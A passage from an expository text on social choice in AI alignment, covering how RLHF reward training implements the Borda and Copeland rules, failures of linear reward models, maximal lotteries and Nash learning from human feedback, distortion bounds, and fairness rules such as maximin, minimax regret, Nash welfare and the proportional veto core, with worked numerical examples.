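a(i, k) × [F_i(kε) − F_i((k − 1)ε)]

subject to a(i, k) × kε ≤ score under hypothesis i. A policy therefore collects the rank gained in each step that its score has passed, which adds up to the volume rank of its score rounded down to a multiple of ε. With ten hypotheses and steps of 0.01, the program has 1,000 such variables, whereas α-approval needs only ten. The rounding also means that the result may fall short of the true optimum, with no fixed bound on the percentage lost.

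The policy at the polytope's centre of mass gives a crude guarantee without the program. Its volume rank is at least 1/e under every hypothesis, so it gets at least about 37% of the highest possible Borda total.

### How RLHF applies the Borda count

A developer who trains a reward model in the usual way is already using a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show this in an idealised case with a single prompt. For every pair of replies y and z, the developer knows the share P(y ≻ z) of annotators who prefer y to z, and the reward model can give each reply any score.

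1. Bradley–Terry training chooses the scores r that minimise the average of −P(y ≻ z) × ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) over pairs of replies. Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), the Bradley–Terry probability for a score gap of t.
2. At the minimum, a tiny change in r(y) doesn't change the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives: average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z).
3. The right-hand side is y's Borda score as a fraction, the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a randomly drawn reply.
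4. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every reply. A reply with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

Suppose A, B and C are three replies and the five hypotheses are five annotators. A beats B in 80% of comparisons, B beats C in 80%, and A beats C in 60%. The fitted rewards are about 0.58 for A, 0 for B and −0.58 for C. With these rewards, the model predicts win rates of 64%, 64% and 76% for the same three comparisons. All three predictions are wrong, but they give each reply the correct average win rate, which is 70% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C. These averages are the Borda counts (7, 5 and 3) divided by ten.

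The result predates machine learning. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. An and Du observe that reward models apply the rule even when their designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

The next stage of training can exaggerate the result. In the idealised case, the trained policy multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(s × reward), where s sets how strongly training favours high-reward replies, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the three replies start out equally likely and s is 1, their probabilities become 53%, 30% and 17%. If s is 5, A gets 94% and C gets 0.3%, although two of the five annotators prefer C to A.

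Many developers also reduce the annotators' answers for each pair to a single majority verdict before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted model then follows the Copeland rule instead, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head majority contests they win. In this example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none.

### Reward models that overrule every voter

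The equivalence requires a separate score for each reply. A real reward model must also score replies that no annotator has seen, so it calculates every score from the same parameters. Its ranking can then violate even unanimous preferences.

Ge and colleagues study linear reward models, which describe each reply by a list of numerical features and score it by a weighted sum of them. They prove that Bradley–Terry training, like any method that minimises a convex loss of the usual kind, can give reply y a lower score than reply z even if every voter prefers y. Such methods also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires that when the majority preferences over all pairs form a single ranking that the model can represent, training returns that ranking.

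Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with one voter and three replies to show what goes wrong. In one version, the voter weights the first feature 0.5 and the second 1. The trainer sees only which reply wins each comparison, and must choose two weights whose squares sum to one.

| Reply | Features | Voter's score | Trained reward |
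|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.094 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The voter prefers c to b, but the trained model scores b higher. Reply a appears in two of the three comparisons and lies far from both b and c, so separating a from them reduces the loss most. The best weights are about (0.998, 0.055), with a total loss of 1.34. To rank c above b, the model would have to weight the second feature more heavily than the first, which would reduce a's lead over both and raise the loss to at least 1.49.

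The limit on the weights is essential here. Without it, the trainer could choose very large weights in the same proportion as the voter's, which would rank all three replies correctly and bring the loss close to zero. When voters disagree, their disagreement also restrains the weights, because a large gap between two disputed replies fits one side's answers well but produces a large loss on the other side's.

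The example from Ge and colleagues works this way. One bloc of voters scores replies by the sum of two features, and another by the negative of the first feature. They rank replies at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in opposite orders. With suitable bloc sizes, the best compromise rewards only the first feature. Ge and colleagues then add near-copies of all three replies. A near-copy of the third at (−0.01, 0.02) is better than the original for both blocs, by 0.01 each, but the model gives it a lower reward. The difference is so small that correcting it would hardly reduce the loss. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the published proof, but say that it can be corrected and that the theorem stands.)

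More flexible reward models don't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, even with only three voters. It can also occur in neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the size of the parameters is limited. Their polynomial construction needs more replies as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Flexibility therefore helps on a short list of replies, but a language model can produce far more replies than its reward model has parameters.

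These theorems show that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens. With hundreds of annotators, unanimity is rare. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One reply may often be better than another on all three, and a reward model that ranks the worse one higher is then wrong. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the features along with the weights, which the linear model doesn't cover.

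### Repairs

One idea is to train on the majority's verdict for each pair instead of on individual answers. Ge and colleagues show that this restores pairwise majority consistency but not unanimity. No linear rule that uses only majority verdicts can guarantee unanimity, because the verdict is the same whether support is 51% or 100%.

Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, it fills the ranking from the top, one place at a time. For each place, it goes through the remaining replies in order of their Copeland scores and takes the first one for which some set of weights could still produce the ranking so far. It never places a reply above one that every voter prefers to it. Each check for suitable weights is a linear program, and the number of checks grows with the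 square of the number of replies. The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a reply first if a majority of voters do, and a winning reply cannot lose by moving up in a voter's ranking.

The rule assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each voter's ranking, and it replaces ordinary training with a search over rankings. Hollender and Kraiczy try to fix the problem by changing the data while keeping ordinary training. In their three-reply example, a and b are about seven times as far apart as c and b, so the comparison between a and b has much more influence. They prove that if comparisons point in every direction equally often, and all the differences have the same length, a linear reward respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Real data will never be this regular, so the result is best read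 as a reason to balance the comparisons.

Nasipuri and colleagues leave the data unchanged and relax the linear reward by adding a separate correction, called slack, to each reply's score. They use a linear program to find the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. For each pair of replies where all or most voters prefer one, the program requires that reply to outscore the other by at least a fixed margin. If the majority preferences form a cycle, it drops enough of them to break the cycle, but never drops a unanimous preference.

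Suppose three replies have a single feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rank them in ascending or descending order, so it cannot rank the reply with value 1 first, 2 second and 0 last. A weight of 0.5 and slack of 1.5 for the middle reply change the scores to 0, 2 and 1, which gives the required order with a margin of 1. This is the smallest total slack that achieves that margin when the weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1.

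The slack also measures how far the voters' preferences are from anything a linear reward can express. But it exists only for replies in the training set, so a deployed model must score new replies with the linear part alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second program that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset with separate labels from each annotator, the resulting reward had 16.12% fewer axiom violations than a linear reward trained with Bradley–Terry. This is a useful improvement, but about five sixths of the violations remain.

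### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

All of these repairs give each reply a single score, so they always produce a ranking, but majority preferences may not form one. In a Condorcet cycle, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

The running example is close to a cycle. Hypotheses 1 to 3 give identical scores, so a developer might count them as one hypothesis. The three remaining voters would then rank the policies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each policy would beat one rival two votes to one and lose to the other by the same margin, and all three would tie on the Borda count.

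A cycle also appears if all five hypotheses vote, weighted by the earlier credences of 40% for hypothesis 5 and 15% for each of the others. A beats B by 85% to 15%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 55% to 45%. Whichever policy the developer chooses, a weighted majority prefers another one.

A maximal lottery deals with this by randomising. It is based on a game in which two players each name a policy. The first player receives the majority margin of their policy over the other's, and the second loses the same amount.

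| First player names | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| B | −0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |

The game has the same rules for both players and one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither can expect to come out ahead if both play well. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always names the same policy will lose to an opponent who notices. The maximal lottery is the mixture that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. Here it picks A with probability 0.2, B with 0.1 and C with 0.7. Its average margin against each of the three policies is zero, so no other policy or lottery can beat it by majority on average. Against A, for example, the margin is 0.1 × (−0.70) + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.

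A linear program finds the lottery quickly. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn. If one policy beats every other head to head, the lottery selects it with probability 1, so the developer would deploy A if all five hypotheses have equal votes. Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the total probability of that option and its copies, but adding a near-copy can.

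The lottery gives C a 70% probability even though C beats A only narrowly, because B, the only policy that beats C, loses heavily to A. If A's margin over B grew, C's probability would rise and A's would fall. With the same credences as weights, both the Borda count and the average score select A. The lottery guarantees a good result in pairwise votes but no minimum score for anyone. It gives the holders of hypothesis 5 a 10% chance of policy B, which scores 0.1 for them.

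### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards a maximal lottery. The developer fits a preference model that predicts how likely an annotator is to prefer one reply over another. Unlike a reward model, this model can represent a cycle, because it doesn't assign each reply a fixed score. The policy then generates replies, the preference model compares them with replies from an opponent drawn from the policy's training history, and training makes the winning kinds of reply more likely.

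The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. For a single prompt with a finite list of replies, this is the maximal lottery. In practice, developers also penalise both competing policies for diverging from the original model, and the modified game has a single equilibrium. The theoretical guarantees apply to that equilibrium and may not hold for a policy whose training stops early or relies on an inaccurate preference model.

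### How much average utility a rule can lose

Neither method observes how strongly people feel, so Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility users could lose under each. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method selects. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

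Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers y to z with probability σ(η × (u(y) − u(z))). The number η measures how closely choices follow utilities. Gölz and colleagues let the number of users grow without limit, with one comparison from each, and prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) ÷ (1 − e^−η)

when there are many replies to choose from. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this. For the Borda count, and therefore for RLHF without a penalty for drifting, they prove only that the distortion is at most the square of this expression and, when η is large, at least about η.

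| η | Chance of choosing the better reply when the gap is 1 | Best possible guarantee (maximal lotteries) | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable answers make the guarantee worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. When η is small, a strong preference produces a more lopsided split than a weak one, but when η is large, people choose the better reply almost every time, whether they prefer it strongly or moderately.

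The proof that no rule can do better uses a population that looks indifferent between replies. Take η = 5 and suppose that about 20% of users get a utility of 1 from reply a and 0 from every other reply. The other 80% get 0 from a and 0.1 from every other reply. When a is compared with another reply, the minority almost always chooses a, while the majority chooses the other reply only 62% of the time. Every reply therefore wins half of its comparisons, so no rule can identify a from them. But a has an average utility of 0.20, about 2.5 times the 0.08 of each other reply.

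The guarantee for maximal lotteries follows from a short argument. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, the S-shaped curve σ stays between straight lines, and for any two policies x and y

(x's win rate against y) − ½ ≤ η × (x's average utility ÷ 4 − ℓ × y's average utility)

where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½) ÷ η. Let x be the maximal lottery and y the policy with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half the time, so the right-hand side cannot be negative. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the lottery's, which is the bound above. The corresponding proof for the Borda count uses the inequality twice, because it has to compare both policies with the average reply, and this squares the factor.

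The gap widens when the policy must stay close to the original model. Maximal lotteries, in the form of Nash learning, keep the same guarantee relative to the best policy within the permitted distance, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve a popular reply c that the policy is hardly allowed to use. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order of the other two replies wrong, and the policy has to choose between them. The example depends on a large mismatch between the replies in the comparisons and those the original model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

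These are worst cases, and measured losses can be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group. They reduced this to 1.08 with a method that lets the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. In theory, this method matches the best possible guarantee for every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a chatbot's possible replies, so the size of the improvement may not carry over.

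Distortion is also an awkward standard for judging voting rules, because it assumes that everyone's utility lies on a common scale from 0 to 1 and that the aim is the highest average. Someone who turned to rankings because comparing utility between voters seemed meaningless has no reason to accept it. For a developer who wants the highest average and has only comparisons between options, distortion is a good reason to choose maximal lotteries over the Borda count.

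### What rankings discard

Voting mainly loses information about how far apart the options score under each hypothesis. Suppose A's score under each of hypotheses 1 to 3 falls from 1 to 0.71, just above B's 0.7, and its score under hypothesis 4 falls from 0.2 to 0. Every ranking stays the same, so the Borda count still selects A by 7 points to 5. But A's scores now sum to 2.13, compared with 2.9 for B. Choosing A over B raises the score by 0.01 under each of the first three hypotheses and lowers it by 0.8 under hypothesis 4.

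Rankings also don't show whether any option is good enough. C is the favourite under hypothesis 5 with a score of 0.5, but it would still be the favourite at 0.21, just above A's 0.2. If a safety team only ranks two dangerous chatbots, the developer learns which is less dangerous but not that neither should be released. So a developer cannot work out acceptance thresholds from votes alone.

A ranking of finished policies also doesn't determine how mixtures of them would rank. Hypothesis 4 ranks B first, C second and A last. With its actual scores, an even lottery between A and B averages 0.45, slightly worse than C at 0.5. If C scored 0.4, the ranking would be the same, but the lottery would be better than C. Applying Borda to the whole polytope avoids this problem, but it requires a reward function for each hypothesis and so loses the advantage of easy elicitation.

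Rules that favour equality have a similar problem. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first. If each person makes only one comparison, an evenly divided population produces the same 50–50 split as one in which everyone is indifferent, so the developer cannot tell the two apart.

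Collecting slightly more information from each person recovers much of what is missing. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter and how common each is, under mild assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of replies. Asking people to pick the best of three replies can also work, and response times may reveal how strongly they feel.

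## Protecting the worst-served hypotheses

A majority vote can choose a policy that is disastrous under a few hypotheses, because votes don't record how bad a policy is under the hypotheses that rank it last. Some rules avoid this by judging each policy on its lowest score or largest loss under any hypothesis. Others give each group of hypotheses influence in proportion to its size. In the running example, three of the best-known rules each select a different policy.

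| Rule | A | B | C | Best single policy | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (lowest score) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | C | C alone |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | B | 37.5% A, 33.3% B, 29.2% C |
| Nash welfare (product of scores) | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.031 | A | 57% A, 7% B, 36% C |

### Maximin

Maximin selects the policy whose lowest score is highest:

maximise, over all policies, the minimum over i of (score under hypothesis i)

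On the polytope this is a linear program that maximises a number t subject to every score being at least t. The largest such t is the highest common threshold that the unanimity rule could meet. C wins with a lowest score of 0.5, and no lottery improves on it. When several policies tie on the lowest score, Alamdari and colleagues compare their second-lowest scores, then their third-lowest, and so on.

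The rule is usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. He argued that they would make the worst place as good as possible, because they would have no basis for assigning probabilities to the places and could not accept the worst results of a gamble. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment but gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone, which leads to maximising the average instead.

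In the running example, someone with an equal chance of holding each hypothesis faces a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0.2 under A, or a certain 0.5 under C. If the scores are utilities as expected-utility theory defines them, they already reflect any reluctance to gamble, and Harsanyi has the stronger case. But Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions and measured people's positions by goods such as income, so maximin over reward functions is only loosely Rawlsian.

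Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply maximin to writing one statement that a whole group can endorse. Maximin suits this task because a statement that one participant finds absurd is not a consensus, however much the others like it. Blair and Larson represent each participant by a language model that reflects that person's opinions and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They score each statement by the lowest log-probability that any of these models assigns to it, and search for the statement with the highest score.

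For most other tasks, the main worry is that a single pessimistic hypothesis can determine the result. Suppose the developer adds a sixth hypothesis under which A scores 0.06, B 0.05 and C 0.04. Maximin now selects A because of a difference of 0.02 under a hypothesis that no policy serves well, and the scores under the other five hypotheses no longer affect the choice.

*Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* (Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues, 2024) gives a more dramatic example from federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. There are ten parties, and the possible models lie along a line. From one end of the line to the other, the utility of each of nine parties falls steadily from 1 towards 0. The tenth party's utility rises from about 0 to only 0.1 over the first nine tenths of the line, then climbs steeply to 1. Maximin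 selects the model that gives everyone 0.1, although nine of the ten could have had 1.

Randomising would help a good deal in this case, since an even chance of either end gives every party an expected utility of about 0.5. The other nine parties still lose half their utility to one outlier. That may be right if the outlier is a group of patients with unusual needs, but not if its data is corrupted.

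### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between the best score available under a hypothesis and the score of the policy chosen. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use it for a single user whose reward function is only partly known. If f and g are occupancy measures and r is a reward function, then

regret(f, r) = (maximum over g of r·g) − r·f

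and the minimax regret policy is the f that makes the largest regret, over all candidate reward functions r, as small as possible. If that regret is δ, no other policy can do better by more than δ under any candidate. Regan and Boutilier credit the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

They argue that maximin is too conservative because it penalises a policy for a low score even when no policy could do better. Regret penalises only avoidable losses. The sixth hypothesis above produces a regret of at most 0.02 among the three policies, so it has no effect on the choice.

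When each policy is compared with the best of the three, the regrets are as follows.

| Policy | Hyps. 1–3 | Hyp. 4 | Hyp. 5 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

B wins even though it has the lowest single score of the three. The best lottery has a regret of about 0.246 under every hypothesis. Its scores are 0.754 under hypotheses 1 to 3, 0.454 under hypothesis 4 and 0.254 under hypothesis 5.

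For a short list of hypotheses, a linear program finds this lottery. The problem is harder when the developer knows only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. Regan and Boutilier show that it is enough to check the corners of the set of possible reward functions, and to compare the policy at each corner with the best policy for that corner. But with 20 state-action pairs there are already about a million corners. Their algorithm therefore builds up the list gradually:

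1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of reward functions.
2. Find the reward function, among all those possible, under which this policy has the most regret.
3. Add that function to the list and repeat, until step 2 finds no regret larger than the one from step 1.

The second step is slow because it needs an integer variable for each state-action pair. Its result also helps decide what to ask the user next. Regan and Boutilier ask whether a particular reward is at least some value, and concentrate on the rewards where an answer could reduce the regret. They find that a policy can be close to optimal while most of the reward function remains imprecise.

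Minimax regret also has a contractualist defence. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an action is wrong if others could reasonably reject every principle that would justify it. Each person's objection is considered separately, and different people's objections are not added together. Suppose each hypothesis is represented by a person, and regret measures the strength of that person's objection. The person representing hypothesis 4 then has an objection of 0.5 to A, those representing hypotheses 1 to 3 each have an objection of 0.5 to C, and the strongest objection to B is 0.4. This makes B the easiest policy to justify to each person individually.

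On this reading, the argument leaves out how many hypotheses share an objection. The objection to C comes from three hypotheses and the objection to A from only one, but the two policies tie. Similarly, a million people who each lose 0.39 would count for less than one who loses 0.4. The strength of an objection may also depend on how badly off the person would be, so someone with a score of 0.1 may have a stronger complaint than someone who falls from 1 to 0.5. Accounting for this moves the argument back towards maximin.

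Regret also depends on which policies are available. Suppose the developer adds a policy that scores 1 under hypothesis 5 and 0 under all the others. Nobody would deploy this policy, which has a regret of 1 itself, but it raises the best available score under hypothesis 5 from 0.5 to 1. The largest regret becomes 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, while C stays at 0.5. Adding the policy therefore switches the choice from B to C.

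Regan and Boutilier avoid this by comparing each policy with every policy the system could follow, so the list of finished versions doesn't matter. In the running example, though, the best possible score under every hypothesis is 1, so regret is 1 minus the score, and minimising the largest regret is the same as maximising the lowest score. Minimax regret can differ from maximin only if the best attainable scores differ between hypotheses, so a developer who normalises scores over all possible policies gets maximin again.

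A contractualist could instead defend some dependence on the menu of policies, because an objection to a policy is stronger when a better one was available. However, it seems unreasonable for the holder of hypothesis 5 to complain about not getting a policy that would be the worst possible for everyone else. The developer could measure regret only against policies that meet a minimum standard under every hypothesis, but would then have to choose that standard.

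### Nash welfare and bargaining

Nash welfare is the product of the scores. It comes from the bargaining theory of the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 considered two people who can agree on any of several outcomes, or fail to agree and receive fixed fallback utilities. He proved that four conditions determine the agreement. It must be Pareto optimal, treat people in identical positions identically, stay the same when anyone's utility is rescaled, and stay the same when options that were not chosen are removed. The only solution is to maximise

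(score 1 − fallback 1) × (score 2 − fallback 2)

among outcomes that leave neither person below their fallback, and the formula extends to more people with one factor for each.

With fallbacks of 0, a proportional gain for one hypothesis offsets the same proportional loss for another. Switching from A to C halves the scores under three hypotheses and multiplies them by 2.5 under the other two. This multiplies the product by 0.5³ × 2.5², or 0.78, so A wins. The best lottery does better than any single policy, scoring 0.8 under hypotheses 1 to 3, 0.34 under hypothesis 4 and 0.3 under hypothesis 5, with a product of 0.053.

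Doubling every score under one hypothesis doubles the product for every policy, so the choice stays the same. The choice does depend on the fallback. If the parties would otherwise keep a system that scores 0.1 under every hypothesis, the products become 0.0073 for A, 0 for B and 0.0102 for C, so C is chosen. Bargaining theory suits companies negotiating over a shared system, since each has a real alternative. It is harder to justify for users without one, because a poor fallback weakens a person's bargaining position, and the reasons for that poor fallback may be unfair.

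Nash welfare also protects groups. Suppose each group of hypotheses could control a share of the lottery's probability equal to its share of the list. A lottery is in the core if no group could use its share alone to make at least one member better off and none worse off. In the running example, C is not in the core because hypotheses 1 to 3 could put their 60% on A and score at least 0.6, compared with the 0.5 they get from C. B is not in the core either, because hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and 5 could put their 80% on A and score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.16, which is better for all of them than B. A is the only single policy in the core, and only narrowly, since hypotheses 4 and 5 could put their 40% on C and match, but not beat, the 0.2 that A gives them.

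Blair and Larson rely on the result that any lottery with the highest Nash welfare is in the core. Let p be such a lottery. For any other lottery q, divide each hypothesis's score under q by its score under p. The average of these ratios cannot exceed 1, because otherwise a small shift from p towards q would increase the product of the scores. If a group of k out of n hypotheses could do better with its k/n share of the probability, each member's ratio would be at least n/k, and at least one would be higher. The group's ratios would then add up to more than n, which is impossible.

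Finding the lottery means maximising the sum of the logarithms of the scores, a convex problem that is easy to solve for a short list of policies. Blair and Larson's test allowed three tokens at each of four steps, which gave only 81 possible statements. Allowing 50 tokens at each of 20 steps would give about 10³⁴. That growth is one reason to use a heuristic search when the developer needs a real statement.

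In *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (2022), Chaudhury and colleagues claim that core-based fairness resists noisy data from some participants better than egalitarian methods do. They point out that the guarantee depends on concave utilities, which neural networks generally don't have. A policy's scores are linear in its occupancy measure, so they are concave over the polytope of occupancy measures, but generally not over a network's parameters.

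### Between the average and the minimum

A developer need not choose between the average and the strict minimum. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) scores policies by generalised p-means:

((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it ranks policies as Nash welfare does, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. In the running example, the best single policy is A for every p above about −0.16 and C for every p below that, so B is never the best.

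Another family of rules sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) uses one such rule, generalised Gini welfare, in which a parameter ρ moves the result from the average to the minimum. With weights of 1, ρ, ρ², ρ³ and ρ⁴, for example, A wins if ρ is above about 0.69, and C wins if it is below. The conditional value at risk from earlier is a related rule that gives equal weight to the lowest scores and none to the rest. Both families make the trade-off explicit, but neither gives a reason to prefer one parameter value to another.

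With any rule that isn't linear, the developer also has to decide whether to apply it to each run of the system or to scores averaged over many runs. Suppose a coin flip gives two stakeholders scores of either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each stakeholder averages 0.5, so the lowest average is 0.5, but the lowest score in every run is 0. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* recommends evaluating each run when a single run matters most, and averaging first when rewards accumulate over repeated runs. An organ-allocation decision is closer to the first case, and a chatbot answering many small requests is closer to the second.

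### Quantile fairness

Quantile fairness applies the maximin idea to volume ranks, which don't change when a stakeholder's scores are rescaled. A policy is q-quantile fair if its volume rank is at least q for every stakeholder. Alamdari and colleagues adapt quantile fairness from research on dividing indivisible goods and look for the policy with the highest q.

The policy at the polytope's centre of mass, or centroid, always reaches a q of at least 1/e, or about 36.8%, which is why α-approval could satisfy everyone at levels below that. Because scores are linear, the centroid's score under any hypothesis is the mean score of a random policy, so the bound depends on how few policies can score at or below the mean. In an arbitrary collection, there can be very few. For example, if 99 policies score 1 and one scores 0, the mean is 0.99 and only one policy falls below it.

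A convex body cannot be this lopsided. By Grünbaum's inequality, the worst case is a cone whose tip has the lowest score. In d dimensions, the centroid of a cone lies d/(d + 1) of the way from the tip to the base. The policies that score no higher than the centroid form a smaller copy of the cone, so their share of the volume is

(d ÷ (d + 1))^d

The guarantee is 50% in one dimension, 44.4% in two and 42.2% in three, and it falls towards 1/e as the number of dimensions d grows. It applies to every stakeholder at once, regardless of their rewards or how many stakeholders there are.

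No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose a system has one state and three actions, and each of three stakeholders dislikes a different action but is indifferent between the other two. The possible policies form a triangle, the simplest case of a shape called a simplex. Every policy gives at least one action a probability of one third or more. For the stakeholder who dislikes that action, the only policies that are no better are those that use it at least as often, and they fill at most (2/3)², or 44.4%, of the triangle. With ℓ actions and ℓ stakeholders, the limit is (1 − 1/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which approaches 1/e. (In the example that Alamdari and colleagues print, each stakeholder likes one action instead. With many actions, that version only rules out guarantees above about 63%.)

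The centroid is a poor policy to deploy, since it is the same whatever the stakeholders want. It shows only that the best q is at least 1/e. To find the best q, Alamdari and colleagues use a binary search:

1. Choose a value of q halfway between the highest known to be possible and the lowest known to be impossible.
2. For each stakeholder, find the score that corresponds to a volume rank of q. This takes a second binary search, with an estimate of the polytope's volume at each step.
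3. Use a linear program to check whether any policy reaches all these scores. If so, try a higher q, and otherwise a lower one.
4. Once the interval is small enough, choose the policy with the highest total score among those that reach the best q found.

Seven rounds are enough to find q to within one percentage point.

In the running example, the triangle of lotteries over A, B and C can stand in for the polytope of all possible policies, which the example lacks. The triangle's centroid is an equal mixture of the three, and its lowest rank is 47%, under hypothesis 4. The best lottery, about 32% A, 37% B and 32% C, has a rank of about 52% under every hypothesis. Its scores are 0.73 under hypotheses 1 to 3, 0.48 under hypothesis 4 and 0.26 under hypothesis 5.

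Equal ranks don't imply equal benefits. For the toy chatbot with a strict and an open hypothesis, the Borda policy answers 9% of risky requests and has volume ranks of 99.5% under the strict hypothesis and 95.4% under the open one. The quantile-fair policy answers 24% and has a rank of 96.8% under both. Switching from the Borda policy to the quantile-fair policy raises the open hypothesis's score by 1.5% of the range between its worst and best possible scores, but lowers the strict hypothesis's score by nearly 8% of its range. If the additional risky answers injure people, equal ranks are a poor reason to allow them.

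Supporters of ranks can reply that nobody has shown how to compare points under the two hypotheses, so a claim that one stakeholder loses more than another also needs a defence. This is a fair reason to use ranks when little is known about the stakes, but not when one stakeholder can document an injury.

### The proportional veto core

Maximin, minimax regret and quantile fairness do not depend on how many stakeholders share a view. Removing hypotheses 2 and 3, which duplicate hypothesis 1, would not change any of their choices. The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, does depend on group size, because a group with a given share of the stakeholders can rule out the same share of the options.

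*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) illustrates the idea with 60 people who rank three options a, b, c and 40 who rank them b, c, a. A majority vote selects a. Under a proportional veto, any group of more than a third of the people can veto one of the three options, so the 40 can rule out a and the 60 can rule out c, which leaves b. Ianovski and Kondratev accept that a may be better when electing a president, who needs majority support to govern. They think b is better when choosing a meeting time or the terms for ending an armed conflict, because an outcome that 40% of people cannot accept would defeat the purpose.

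In general, a group T blocks an option if all its members prefer more than a fraction 1 − |T|/n of the options to it. The core consists of the options that no group blocks. Moulin proved that the core is never empty. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) cites his result that no larger veto power can guarantee a nonempty core.

If A, B and C are the only options, the core of the running example contains only A. Hypotheses 1 to 3 all rank C last and are numerous enough to veto it. Hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and 5 all prefer A to B. Together they make up four fifths of the stakeholders, which is enough to veto two of the three options, so they can rule out B and C and leave A. Hypothesis 4 ranks A last, but one stakeholder in five is too few to veto one of three options.

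A continuous range of policies allows finer vetoes. Chaudhury and colleagues prove that the core still exists, up to a small tolerance, and Alamdari and colleagues apply the same method to the polytope. The stakeholders take turns removing the remaining policies they like least, each up to slightly less than 1/n of the original volume. The developer then chooses the remaining policy with the highest total score.

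To see why this works, suppose a group T blocks the final policy. Its members all prefer some set of policies, with more than 1 − |T|/n of the volume, to the final one. None of them can have removed anything from that set, because they would have removed the final policy first. But together they removed about |T|/n of the volume from outside it. The two parts add up to more than the whole, which is impossible. (The tolerance in the definition covers the small amount that each stakeholder leaves.)

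The order of the turns can change the result. In the triangle of lotteries, suppose hypotheses 1 to 3 go first. If hypothesis 5 goes last, the remaining lottery scores about 0.38 under hypothesis 4 and 0.32 under hypothesis 5. If hypothesis 4 goes last, these scores become 0.50 and 0.22. Hypotheses 1 to 3 score about 0.76 either way.

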